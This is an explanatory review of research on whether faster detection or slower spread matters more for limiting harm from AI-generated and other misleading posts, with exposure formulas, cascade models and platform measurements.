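# Does detection speed or diffusion speed determine the harm from AI-generated deception?

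## The question, the terms and the sequence of delays

AI-generated deception is false or misleading content made or altered with artificial intelligence, such as a fabricated video of a politician, a cloned voice on the telephone or an invented news article. On social media it can reach most of its audience within hours. Platforms, fact-checkers and ordinary users start late and need time to find it, judge it and act on it. Better detection is the natural remedy if the harm depends mainly on how fast they work, but slowing the spread may do more if the speed of the content matters more.

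Suppose that at noon someone posts a fake video in which a mayor warns that the city's tap water is poisoned. At 12:06 a viewer replies that the voice sounds wrong. By 1:30 p.m. the video has 50,000 views. When the platform labels it at 7 p.m., it has 85,000. Without the label, it would eventually have reached 100,000.

Diffusion is the video's spread to new viewers through resharing, recommendation or direct sending. A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from the original post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade by its depth, the longest chain of reposts from person to person, and its breadth, the largest number of reposts at any one level. A post's half-life is the time it takes to receive half of all the views it will ever get. The mayor's video has a half-life of 90 minutes,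 close to the median of about 80 minutes that *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated for a random sample of posts on Twitter, now X.

Detection means finding out that content is false or AI-generated, whether by software, experts or users. The viewer at 12:06 had arguably done this already. The intervention delay is longer. It runs from publication until a label, note, correction or removal takes effect for viewers, which took seven hours in the example. The remaining share is the fraction of the post's eventual views or reshares still to come at that moment, here 15,000 out of 100,000, or 15%.

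The remaining share limits how many views a label can prevent. A perfect label at 7 p.m. could have prevented 15% of the views, and one that halved further viewing would have prevented 7.5%. Slaughter and colleagues distinguish a "growth perspective", which covers only what happens after a correction appears, from an "overall perspective", which covers the post's whole life. A late correction can look strong from the growth perspective but weak overall. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (Castillo, El-Haddad and colleagues, 2013) had earlier defined an article's effective shelf-life as the time it takes to collect a chosen fraction of all the visits it will ever receive, with half-life as the 50% case. A label that arrives at the 85% shelf-life leaves a remaining share of 15%. Researchers can't observe this share directly for a real post that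 was labelled, because the label may change the views that follow, so they estimate it from similar posts that had no label.

### From publication to a corrected viewer

Between noon and 7 p.m., someone or something had to notice the video, someone had to reach a verdict on it, the platform had to act, and the action had to reach people. "Detection speed" usually refers only to the first step, though any of the four can be the slowest.

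People often notice misleading posts quickly. Some of the best evidence comes from Community Notes, the corrections that users or AI systems write on X, which appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts for those that disputed the post with reasons or evidence. The first such comment came a median of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, after publication. The first note came after 9.7 hours.

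Six minutes is probably somewhat too early. The classifier's labels matched human ones on about 91% of a small test set, and the average post had some 1,200 comments, so a few misread early replies could make the median too early. A stricter check by the same team found a weaker result, with about half of the comments that linked to a fact-checking site coming before the first note. An objection also doesn't establish that a post is false, since people dispute true posts too.

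The verdict takes longer. The annual report of Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, describes a fabricated article in the style of the *Guardian* that purported to be by Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary. Checking such a claim can require primary sources or confirmation from a public body, and neither may be available quickly. For misleading tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian conflict, *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) gives a median delay of six days, and a mean of 30, before fact-checkers published a debunking article. The median tweet in that collection had received 90% of its retweets within 28 hours. A typical tweet therefore had well under a tenth of its retweets still to come when a typical fact-check appeared.

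In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions*, Heuer (2025) writes that identification, the point at which people agree that a story is false, typically comes 10 to 20 hours after creation. The six-minute figure from Zhang and colleagues is much shorter, but it measures a different event, the first reasoned objection.

Crowds also need time for this step. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) analysed 30,791 Community Notes on health. The median wait was 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours from that note to its first rating of helpful or not helpful. In the slowest tenth of cases, the second wait was longer than three days. Some of this time improves accuracy. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that very fast removal may remove more legitimate posts.

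Truong and colleagues also describe the delays on the platform's side when content is illegal. Automated systems catch some posts at once. The rest stay up until the platform finds them later or someone reports them. The platform may then need more time to assess a post against its own rules and national law before removing it everywhere or blocking it in certain countries. Published figures can leave out much of this delay because platforms' transparency reports typically give the time from notice to action. A post that circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, and comes down an hour after the report, is recorded as taking one hour.

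*Automated Transparency* (2024), an analysis of the database in which platforms report their moderation decisions to the European Union, measures delay over the longer interval, from posting to decision. Platforms that detected illegal content automatically were less likely to show a delay. YouTube was an exception, so automatic detection evidently does not guarantee a quick decision.

The action then has to reach someone. In the data of Wu and colleagues, 87.9% of health notes never collected enough ratings to leave the "Needs More Ratings" category, so ordinary readers never saw them. A median delay leaves these notes out because they were never shown. Some presumably deserved to stay hidden, and a post can have several notes, so the figure overstates how many misleading posts went without a correction. But it shows why coverage, the fraction of deceptive items that an intervention reaches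 at all, needs to be measured separately from speed.

Even when a label appears, it reaches only people who view the post afterwards. The 85,000 views before 7 p.m. were of the unlabelled video, and those viewers will learn of the correction only if they return to the post or hear about it elsewhere. Copies of the video on other accounts need their own labels.

### The kinds of intervention

The measures that come up most often in the research differ in which of these steps they depend on.

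- A detector is software that estimates whether a file is AI-generated or altered; its false-positive rate is the fraction of authentic items that it wrongly flags.
- A provenance mark is a verifiable record of where a media file came from and how it was changed, carried in signed metadata or a watermark.
- A label is a notice on the post itself, for instance that the content is disputed or AI-generated.
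- A fact-check is a published examination of a claim, with evidence and a verdict; Community Notes are a short, crowd-written form of it.
- Removal takes the post down, for everyone or for users in one country.
- A limit on sharing makes content travel more slowly or less far, for example through a cap on forwarding, a prompt before resharing or a lower place in recommendations.

Fact-checks and notes are forms of debunking, which means correcting a falsehood after people have met it. Prebunking means warning or preparing them beforehand.

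Heuer sorts interventions by whether they can start before anyone creates a falsehood, before anyone has identified it, or afterwards. Media literacy teaching belongs to the first phase, tools that help readers find evidence for a claim to the second, and deletion and labels on individual articles to the third. Faster detection mainly helps measures that can't start until a post has been judged false. A cap on forwarding can apply to every post from the first minute, so it doesn't require a verdict, but it restricts true posts too. Of the 34 misinformation experts Heuer surveyed, 38% thought deletion, the measure that stops a post most completely, would help people deal with misinformation, and 35% disagreed.

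### False content and AI-generated content

"AI-generated" describes how content was made, and "false" describes what it leads people to believe. An AI illustration for a recipe deceives nobody. Real footage of an old flood deceives people when its caption places it in another country this week, and even a perfect AI detector will pass it as authentic.

People have long used this kind of false context. For *AMMeBa* (2024), Dufour, Pathak and colleagues had human raters classify the images and other media in about 136,000 English-language fact-checks published through November 2023. The most common image manipulation was a false claim about what a picture showed, often with the picture itself unaltered. AI-generated content was rare until the spring of 2023 and then rose sharply.

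AI content's share of fact-checks has kept rising but remains a minority. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), the monthly report of a European fact-checking network, counts 1,525 fact-checks from September 2026, of which 235, or 15%, dealt with content created or manipulated with AI. They included videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and an image of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations. The share is higher in Britain, where Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) puts it at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact's annual report still found misleading use of genuine information more common than outright fabrication. Fact-checkers choose their cases, so these percentages don't measure how much AI content is in circulation, and they leave out AI content that nobody had reason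 to check.

Much false AI content also seems to do little damage. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts on X that had received helpful Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7% involved AI-generated content. A language model, whose ratings the team checked against human coders, rated these posts as less believable and less harmful than the other misleading posts, and they were more often entertainment. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact with the University of Westminster, assessed the risk from 112 false or misleading items from January 2025 to March 2026. It found little or no potential for specific consequences in 66 of them, but substantive potential in the other 46. The items are a snapshot, and the ratings concern potential more than observed damage.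 An average response time across all AI content would mix the potentially harmful cases with the harmless ones.

### What could determine the harm

Most research on speed measures exposure, which is easier to count than harm. Truong and colleagues distinguish impressions, the number of times users see a piece of content, from reach, the number of different users who see it. Harm is more varied than either. The study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster lists eight fields of harm, including social unrest, financial loss through scams, damage to health and shifts in political attitudes. Some of these can follow directly from a single false item, while others build up through repeated exposure to similar claims. There is no reason to expect the same delay to matter equally for all of them.

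One possible answer is that detection speed determines the harm. On this view, platforms can do little about how fast people share, the response is the slow part, and each hour saved prevents further views of the deceptive content. This assumes that sooner is better, which is mostly plausible but not certain. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (Alani and Burel, 2025) treats the best moment for a correction as an open question, since a correction can also draw attention to a claim few people had noticed.

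The opposite answer is that diffusion speed determines the harm. If most views arrive within an hour or two and a sound verdict takes most of a day, cutting the delay from 18 hours to 12 changes very little. Only slower sharing, or a measure already in place when the post appears, would make a difference.

Perhaps neither speed means much alone. An intervention after seven hours is late for a video with a half-life of 90 minutes but early for a rumour that takes a fortnight to start spreading. If so, the harm depends on the ratio of the intervention delay to the half-life, a relation that mathematical models of exposure make exact. If posts kept the same pattern of spread and differed only in pace, halving the delay would help as much as doubling the half-life.

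Speed may also matter less than the discussion so far assumes. If corrections appear within ten minutes but on only one false post in twenty, the other nineteen go uncorrected, so coverage could matter more than delay. Belief could also outlast the correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that people often go on reasoning from a falsehood after reading a well-designed correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. And some deception can do its harm without spreading. If a cloned voice persuades one employee to send a payment, the damage is done when the money leaves the account.

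## Models of how delay changes exposure

One formula can combine the remaining share, coverage and the persistence of false beliefs to show when a faster response greatly reduces harm. Let N be the number of views that a set of deceptive posts would get without intervention, and d the average harm per view. The harm without intervention is then N·d.

Now suppose a platform acts with coverage c, at a moment when the remaining share is R. The action prevents a fraction e of the harm from the later views and repairs a fraction p of the harm from the earlier ones. This gives

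harm = N·d·[1 − c(e·R + p(1 − R))]

The value of e is 1 for a removal that nobody gets around and about 0.5 for a label that half of later viewers ignore. The value of p is zero if no earlier viewer hears of the correction or if nobody can undo the harm.

For the fake video of the mayor, where R is 15%, a label with an e of 0.5 would prevent 7.5% of the harm. If the label also repaired a fifth of the harm to earlier viewers, the total reduction would be 24.5%, and more than two thirds of that benefit would go to people who had already seen the video.

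Delay affects the harm prevented only through R. Each percentage point added to R prevents another c(e − p) percentage points of harm, so speed matters most when c and e are high and p is low. If the platform removes every post, removal is perfectly effective and there is no repair, raising R from 15% to 50% raises the harm prevented from 15% to 50%. If the platform finds one post in twenty, the same increase in R raises the harm prevented from 0.75% to 2.5%. Instant removal would then prevent only 5% of the harm, less than the 7.5% prevented by removing half of all posts at 7 p.m. If a correction works equally well on people who have and haven't seen the falsehood, e equals p and the timing makes no difference.

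The formula treats all views as equally harmful, which is a large simplification, but it does cover deception that never spreads. For the cloned voice on the telephone, N is 1 and R falls to zero when the call ends. After that, only p matters, which in this case is the chance of getting the money back.

### The remaining share

A post usually gathers views more slowly as it ages. In the simplest model, the views still to come halve with every half-life h:

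R = 2^(−delay/h)

With the half-life of 80 minutes that Pfeffer and colleagues estimated for tweets, R is about 59% after one hour, 4% after six hours and 0.04% after 15 hours. Saving six hours is therefore worth much more when the original delay is shorter. Cutting the delay from seven hours to one raises R from 3% to 59%, while cutting it from 18 hours to 12 raises R from about 0.01% to 0.2%.

Real delays vary from post to post. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with mean m, in which short delays are the most common and a few are very long. Weighting R at each delay by the probability of that delay and adding up gives

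expected R = 1/(1 + m·ln2/h)

where ln2 is about 0.693. For a mean of nine hours and a half-life of 80 minutes, the expected R is about 18%. If every delay were exactly nine hours, it would be 1%.

The difference comes from a few fast interventions. About a tenth of the delays in this distribution are shorter than an hour, and they supply nearly half of the expected R. Similarly, immediate labels supply most of R on a platform that labels a fifth of false posts at once and the rest after 11 hours and 15 minutes. Its mean delay is also nine hours, but its average R is just over 20%. If it labeled the slower group after seven hours instead, its mean delay would fall to 5.6 hours, but R would rise only to 22%. The average delay can therefore fall substantially with little effect on exposure.

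The exponential distribution is a fair starting point because, as Truong and colleagues found, it approximates the shorter delays in platforms' removal records, though very long delays are more common than it predicts. The formula also assumes that delay is unrelated to a post's popularity or how fast it spreads. It would overstate the benefit if quick interventions mostly affected posts that few people were going to see.

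Over time, the rate of new views also falls more slowly than an exponential curve. In the data of Pfeffer and colleagues, it seemed to fall roughly as 1/t, where t is the time since posting, so total views grew like a logarithm. *SEISMIC* (2015), a model for predicting retweets, treats all reaction times within the first five minutes as equally likely and longer ones as less likely, following a power law, which also has a long tail. The table shows how much the shape of the curve matters for a post with a half-life of 80 minutes. Its last column uses a logarithmic curve that ends after 24 hours.

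| Delay | R, exponential decay | Expected R, exponential decay and random delay with this mean | R, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 66% | 55% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 39% | 36% |
| 6 hours | 4% | 24% | 24% |
| 9 hours | 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 15 hours | 0.04% | 11% | 8% |

The mayor's video had a long tail of this kind. If its views had decayed exponentially with the same 90-minute half-life, only 4% of them would have come after 7 p.m.

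*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) measures a counterpart to R on Facebook. It covers more than two million posts from the US news ecosystem, which received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In a baseline period before the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, removals prevented 21% of the predicted engagement. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1%.

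### Growth through resharing

So far N has been fixed. But preventing a view also prevents any reshare it would have led to, so an early intervention also prevents views further down the cascade. A branching process models this by having each sharer bring in a random number of further sharers. The average of that number is the reproduction number, n.

Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez (2023), in *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation*, set out the standard results. A cascade is certain to die out if n is 1 or less. If n is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − n) sharers, including the first. If n is above 1, a cascade may keep growing until something outside the model stops it.

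Small changes near the threshold have large effects. Suppose each sharer shows a post to two people, and each of them reshares it with a probability of 49%. Then n is 0.98 and the average cascade has 50 sharers. If the probability falls to 45%, n is 0.9 and the average is 10. Cutting the probability of resharing by about 8% therefore shrinks the average cascade by 80%. A similar cut can take n from just above 1 to just below it, and then the cascade is certain to end.

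Real posts may not be close enough to the threshold for a small cut in resharing to have a large effect. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, estimated n at 0.90 for a collection of shared web links from 2010 and at 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. By the formula for average size, a 10% cut in resharing would shrink the link cascades by almost half and the referendum cascades by only 8%. Large cascades were overrepresented in the sample of links, so 0.90 is probably too high for an ordinary post.

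Posts near the threshold are also hard to identify early on. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) fits two versions of a model to the first ten minutes of the same cascade, which grew from a *New York Times* article. The estimate of n is 0.92 if a tweet's influence fades as a power law and 0.997 if it fades exponentially. This small difference in n raises the implied average cascade size from about 12 to about 333.

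Viewers can also stop a cascade themselves. Gomez and colleagues compare people who recognise a falsehood and don't share it with people who also stop the sharer from passing it on to anyone else. In the example with two contacts and a 49% chance of resharing, stopping the sharer reduces the average cascade from 50 sharers to 3.7. This result assumes that every attempt succeeds, which is generous. The approach is useful in practice because the first sceptical viewer can act without waiting for a platform's verdict.

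The reproduction number does not measure how fast an epidemic grows. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021), a paper on disease, calls the reproduction number an epidemic's "strength" and the growth rate its "speed". Health authorities can stop an epidemic by cutting transmission until the reproduction number is below 1, or by isolating cases at a rate higher than the growth rate. Dushoff and Park prove that these conditions are equivalent. For a video whose shares double every 30 minutes, the second condition means that a platform has to remove copies within an average of about 43 minutes.

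During such exponential growth, halving the delay has the same effect as halving the growth rate. If the video doubles every half hour, it grows 256-fold in four hours. It grows only 16-fold if the platform stops it after two hours, or if it doubles every hour and the platform stops it after four.

The equivalence no longer holds once attention fades. Suppose the video starts by doubling every 30 minutes, but its growth rate halves every 80 minutes as people lose interest. Over eight hours it grows about 14-fold. Stopping it after four hours still allows 10-fold growth, because most of the spread has happened by then. Halving the initial growth rate keeps growth below 4-fold, even with the full eight-hour delay. If a post has already reached nearly everyone who might care about it, neither a slightly earlier label nor slightly slower sharing will reduce exposure much.

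Delaying reshares also has a different effect from preventing them. A pause before each reshare lowers the growth rate but leaves n unchanged, so the cascade can still reach the same final size unless there is a later intervention or interest fades first. A prompt that persuades some people not to reshare lowers both n and the growth rate.

### Models fitted to real posts

The best-known estimate of the effect of delay uses Twitter data from the 2020 US election. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted a branching model to 10.5 million posts in 454 bursts of activity around misleading stories. For each five-minute step, the model predicts the number of posts from the story's "virality", which rises with the follower counts of the accounts that have just posted and fades over time. The team then simulated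 each burst again with various interventions.

Removing all posts about a story after 30 minutes and blocking new ones reduced the total number of posts by 93.8%. Doing so after four hours still reduced it by 55.6%. By then, a single tweet whose views decay exponentially with an 80-minute half-life would have only 12.5% of its views still to come. Stories outlast individual posts because new accounts keep posting about them. A response that comes too late for the first post can therefore still limit the story's spread, if it also covers later posts.

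Some stories spread more slowly still. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) adds measures of emotion, engagement and mental effort to an epidemic model. In one simulation, acting within two days of a surge in sentiment reduced total exposure by a third. The evidence is thin, since the added measures made no difference on a second dataset, from a forum where all three hardly varied.

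Bak-Coleman and colleagues also tested a milder measure, a "circuit breaker" that reduces a story's virality without removing anything, for example by ending its algorithmic promotion. A 10% reduction after four hours lowered the number of posts by 45.3%, nearly as much as full removal. The 10% reduction is larger than it looks because virality in the model follows the logarithm of the audience. For a story in front of a million followers, it is equivalent to losing about three quarters of them. A "nudge" that reduced every account's effective following by 10% from the start lowered the number of posts by 26.4%, which is probably the better guide to what a small change in resharing can do.

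The removal figures assume that the platform acts on every story. If it acted on only one story in five, the harm formula would give about 19% instead of 93.8%, and the simulations also showed a much weaker effect in that case.

The team therefore combined several modest measures: a circuit breaker applied to 5% of content after two hours, removal of a fifth of that content after four hours, a 10% nudge, and bans on repeat spreaders with large followings. Together they reduced the number of posts by 53.3%, and a stricter version reduced it by 63%. Since the circuit breaker and the removals affected only 5% of content, they can account for only about 5 percentage points of the 53.3. Most of the benefit must have come from the nudge and the bans, both of which can work before anyone has judged the new story.

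In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) asked what removing content within 24 hours achieves on a platform as fast as Twitter. They took 24 hours to be the limit under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Act only requires platforms to act "in a timely manner". Schneider and Rizoiu used tweets from the second half of 2022 under two hashtags, #climatescam and #americafirst. For each, they estimated n, here the number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly provokes, and the time by which half of these responses arrive.

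For #climatescam, n was 0.75 and the half-life was 7.5 minutes. Removal at 24 hours still avoided 29% of the harmful posts, because the model's power-law tail leaves about 14% of direct responses for after that point, whereas exponential decay would leave almost none. Preventing those responses also prevents the further responses they would have drawn, so the average tree shrinks from 4 posts to about 2.8. For #americafirst, n was 0.44 and the half-life was 14 minutes, and removal at 24 hours avoided 13%. To avoid 20%, a platform would have had to remove #americafirst posts within 2.2 hours, but could have waited more than a day to remove #climatescam posts.

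Late removal helped more with the faster-spreading topic because its posts provoked more responses. Ranking the two topics by speed of spread alone would have given the opposite order. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the tail and on the assumption that the platform also removes every later harmful post 24 hours after it appears.

In these models, the rest of the network behaves as before when a platform intervenes. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the rest of the network reacts. They calibrated a simulated social network to 819,952 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines, collected on Twitter over 306 days. On day 186, in each of 30 networks of 50,000 accounts, they banned the five accounts that a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content. They then compared the outcome with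 the usual calculation, which deletes the banned accounts' posts from a finished record.

With the best detection method, that calculation predicted a drop of 7.5 percentage points in the daily share of low-quality content. In the running simulation, the drop was 5.9 points, about 21% less than predicted. For the second-best method, the drop was 12% less than predicted, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The remaining users partly offset the drop by resharing low-quality content from other sources. This corresponds to a lower e in the harm formula and suggests that estimates from fixed records are too optimistic.

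The simulation can't show how much an hour's delay in moderation changes exposure, despite the "real-time" in the paper's title, because its reshares start too late. The median time from a post to its first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation, compared with 0.1 hours in the real data.

### Assumptions about detection, appeal and recommendation

The assumptions about detection are the most optimistic in this work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their removal scenario requires a platform to notice a story, check it and act on it everywhere within the stated time. Neither this scenario nor the harm formula accounts for false positives. A platform could raise both c and R by acting on weaker evidence, and the true posts it removed would be missing from both calculations.

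The models differ in their assumptions about the appeal of false content. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way, and Truong and colleagues assume the same of illegal and legal posts in their simulation of takedowns. Verdolotti and colleagues make the appeal of low-quality posts more variable, so a few become very popular. If deceptive posts are more engaging than assumed in a model, its estimate of the harm from delay will be too low.

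Recommendation is harder to represent because outsiders can't see how a platform chooses what to show. For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave out the follower network and use only follower counts. In Truong and colleagues' model, users see only what the accounts they follow have shared. Verdolotti and colleagues add trending posts from elsewhere, but their ranking rules never change. Gleeson and colleagues found that a model fits cascades better if it assumes that people who follow more accounts are less likely to reshare any given post. Such models should therefore include competition for attention, which a recommendation system can alter at any moment.

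The three main models use posts from 2020 to 2022, before AI-generated content became common in fact-checks. None of them includes a producer who responds to a removal by posting a new version. A campaign using AI could post a thousand variants with a hundred views each, where a person would once have made a single video with 100,000 views. Total views would be the same, but a platform would have to find a thousand posts to reach the same coverage.

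## Measurements of how false and AI-generated posts spread

The 80-minute half-life in the calculations above comes from about 5,000 tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues followed in January 2023, just after Twitter began to publish view counts. They recorded each tweet's view count 1,000 times over eleven hours and again after 24 hours, then found when the count had passed half of its 24-hour total. The median time to reach that point was 79.5 minutes, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. They also checked a separate sample of about 22,000 tweets 99 times over half an hour and found that views arrived fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.

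These numbers describe the typical tweet, which hardly anyone sees. After half an hour, the median tweet in the larger sample had seven views, and about 0.5% had more than 1,000. A tweet with seven views counts as much towards the median half-life as one with a million. Pfeffer and colleagues also set aside tweets that go viral days or months later. Even between the first day and the third, views grew by more than 50% for 5.5% of tweets.

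On Twitter, a small share of cascades produced most of the views that came through retweets. *Cascades* (Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) used 16 days of Twitter's own logs to compare how common cascades of each size were with how many views they produced. The smallest cascades made up 91% of the total but supplied only 33% of the views from retweets. The paper uses the term "Impressions Paradox" for the finding that people spend much of their reading time on viral tweets even though their own tweets almost never go viral. The logs covered only the chronological part of the feed, so the figures may differ for an algorithmically ranked feed.

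An estimate of harm should weight each post by its views. Suppose nine tweets get ten views each with a half-life of one hour, and a tenth tweet gets 10,000 views with a half-life of six hours. The median half-life is one hour, but 99% of the views come from the tweet with the six-hour half-life.

Popular false articles seem to keep reaching people for longer than the median tweet does. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) followed 139 of the most popular US news articles from the winter of 2019–20, of which fact-checkers judged 37 false or misleading. The study used follower lists to estimate who could have seen each article and surveys to estimate who would have believed it. The average false article reached half of its likely believers within three hours and 61% within six. After six hours, 39% of likely believers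 were still to be reached, whereas a tweet whose views decay exponentially with an 80-minute half-life would have only 4% of its views still to come. One reason for the gap is that an article gains new tweets as it spreads. The estimate also assumes that every follower of a sharer eventually sees the link, which overstates exposure.

### Video and recommended feeds

News videos on YouTube gather views more slowly still. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, collected hourly views for 48,406 videos from 624 channels in 75 countries. The median half-life was six hours, and a tenth of the videos had half-lives of ten hours or more. Country averages ran from four hours in Malta and Taiwan to 15 in Saudi Arabia. Because the study counted only views in the first 24 hours, half-lives over a video's whole life must be longer. Even with a half-life of six hours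 and exponential decay, a label added after seven hours would come before about 45% of the views, compared with 3% for the typical tweet.

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) uses the timing of comments on TikTok videos as a proxy for the timing of views. Videos that stir up fear about food took 1.82 days to collect half of their comments, compared with 1.03 days for other videos. The frightening videos had fewer views (a median of 1,033, against 2,741), but viewers shared them more than twice as often per view. This is only weak evidence about deception, because comments may well lag behind views and a frightening video need not be false. It does suggest that a correction made after a day can still reach viewers on TikTok.

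Recommended feeds also make it harder to guess which posts will become popular. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app that opens on a feed of recommended short videos, with 4.7 million on Bilibili, a site for longer ones. Views were more unequally distributed on Kuaishou, and ordinary creators had a better chance of producing a hit there. According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), TikTok's main feed also often recommends videos from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow or that have no followers.

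This makes follower counts, which the model of Bak-Coleman and colleagues relies on, a weaker early clue. A platform that used them to decide which posts to check first would miss many popular posts from small accounts. But the platform chooses how long to keep recommending a video, so it can slow the spread without persuading users to share less.

### Whether false news spreads differently

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known comparison of true and false news. The researchers searched Twitter for replies that linked to verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, then traced the retweets of the posts being replied to. This gave about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, with some three million participants. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between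 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, so large accounts did not explain the difference. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, the team found that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, so novelty may be part of their appeal, though the data can't show that it caused the retweets.

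False cascades were also deeper than true ones, meaning they passed through longer chains of people, and broader. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size, and the differences in shape disappeared. Large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever they contain, and false stories produce more large ones. Differences between videos, images, news links and petitions remained under the same comparison, so the method can detect real differences in how things spread. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "infectiousness", or how readily people pass them on.

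In the branching process, greater infectiousness alone can make cascades much larger. If each sharer of a true story brings in 0.5 further sharers on average, the average cascade has two people. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each sharer brings in 0.85 on average, and the average cascade has 6.7 people. The false story will also tend to reach any given size sooner, even if each person waits just as long before resharing it.

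A platform therefore can't recognise a false story by the shape of its cascade. A person or a program must judge the content or the source, which causes delays. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that demoting accounts with large followings, or warning people about stories that have passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that specifically make people less likely to pass on false stories, such as asking them to consider accuracy before they share.

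The effect of making posts harder to reshare depends on who posts them first. Tokita and colleagues simulated an obstacle that made users 75% less likely to retweet a false article. It reduced exposure among users likely to believe the article by at most 16.5%, partly because accounts with large followings had posted many of the articles early on. Making the tweets 75% less likely to appear in anyone's feed reduced that exposure by 68% if the platform acted at once, by at least 60% after an hour, and by 25% or less after ten hours. When a falsehood starts from a large account, exposure depends less on resharing and more on how soon the platform limits the post's visibility.

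Whether lies spread faster than the truth also depends on which true stories are used for comparison. Tokita and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly true and false articles reached half of their likely believers, although the true articles had about 4.8 million potential exposures each and the false ones 450,000. Their true articles included leading stories from mainstream outlets, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues studied claims doubtful enough for a fact-checker to examine. Both results can hold, because false rumours may spread faster than true rumours but not faster than ordinary news from large outlets.

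Vosoughi and colleagues checked whether fact-checkers' choices had distorted their result. Three students judged another 13,240 cascades that none of the six organisations had covered, and the patterns were nearly identical. However, an algorithm had identified these cascades as rumours, so they weren't a sample of ordinary news either. False content also spread faster in a smaller study from Chile, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), drawing in 3,000 users in two hours, while true content took six. Those figures count only replies, about a fifth of all interactions.

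### AI-generated posts

AI-generated posts have another, smaller advantage over other misleading posts on X. Among the posts with helpful Community Notes that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, the AI-generated ones received on average 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes. After adjustment for followers, topic, tone, the presence of images or video and other features, the differences were 12%, 16% and 19%. The AI-generated posts spread more even though the accounts that posted them averaged about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the other posts.

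*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers a wider and more recent set of posts. Its dataset, CONVEX, draws on Community Notes written between January 2021 and January 2026, whether or not raters found them helpful. It pairs notes with posts, 66,135 of them about images and 86,131 about videos. The paper classifies the media as AI-generated, edited or miscaptioned (real pictures or footage with a misleading description). It counts a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month and type of media. The viral factor in the table is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts.

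| | Share of posts | Viral factor | Median time to first note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 hours |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 hours |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 hours |
| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 hours |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 hours |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 hours |

AI-generated images are disproportionately likely to go viral, but miscaptioned images are so much more common that they still make up more of the viral misleading images. Multiplying the first two columns gives rough shares of about a quarter for AI-generated images and more than half for miscaptioned ones. For video, the shares are about 16% and 73%. Even a perfect detector of AI content would therefore not flag most of the viral posts in this dataset.

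AI posts owed their popularity more to likes than to reposts and replies, while miscaptioned posts provoked more discussion. This fits the raw figures of Drolsbach and colleagues, in which likes showed the largest gap. A like doesn't pass a post on as a repost does, but ranking algorithms commonly take likes into account, so likes can bring a post more viewers without a large cascade of reposts.

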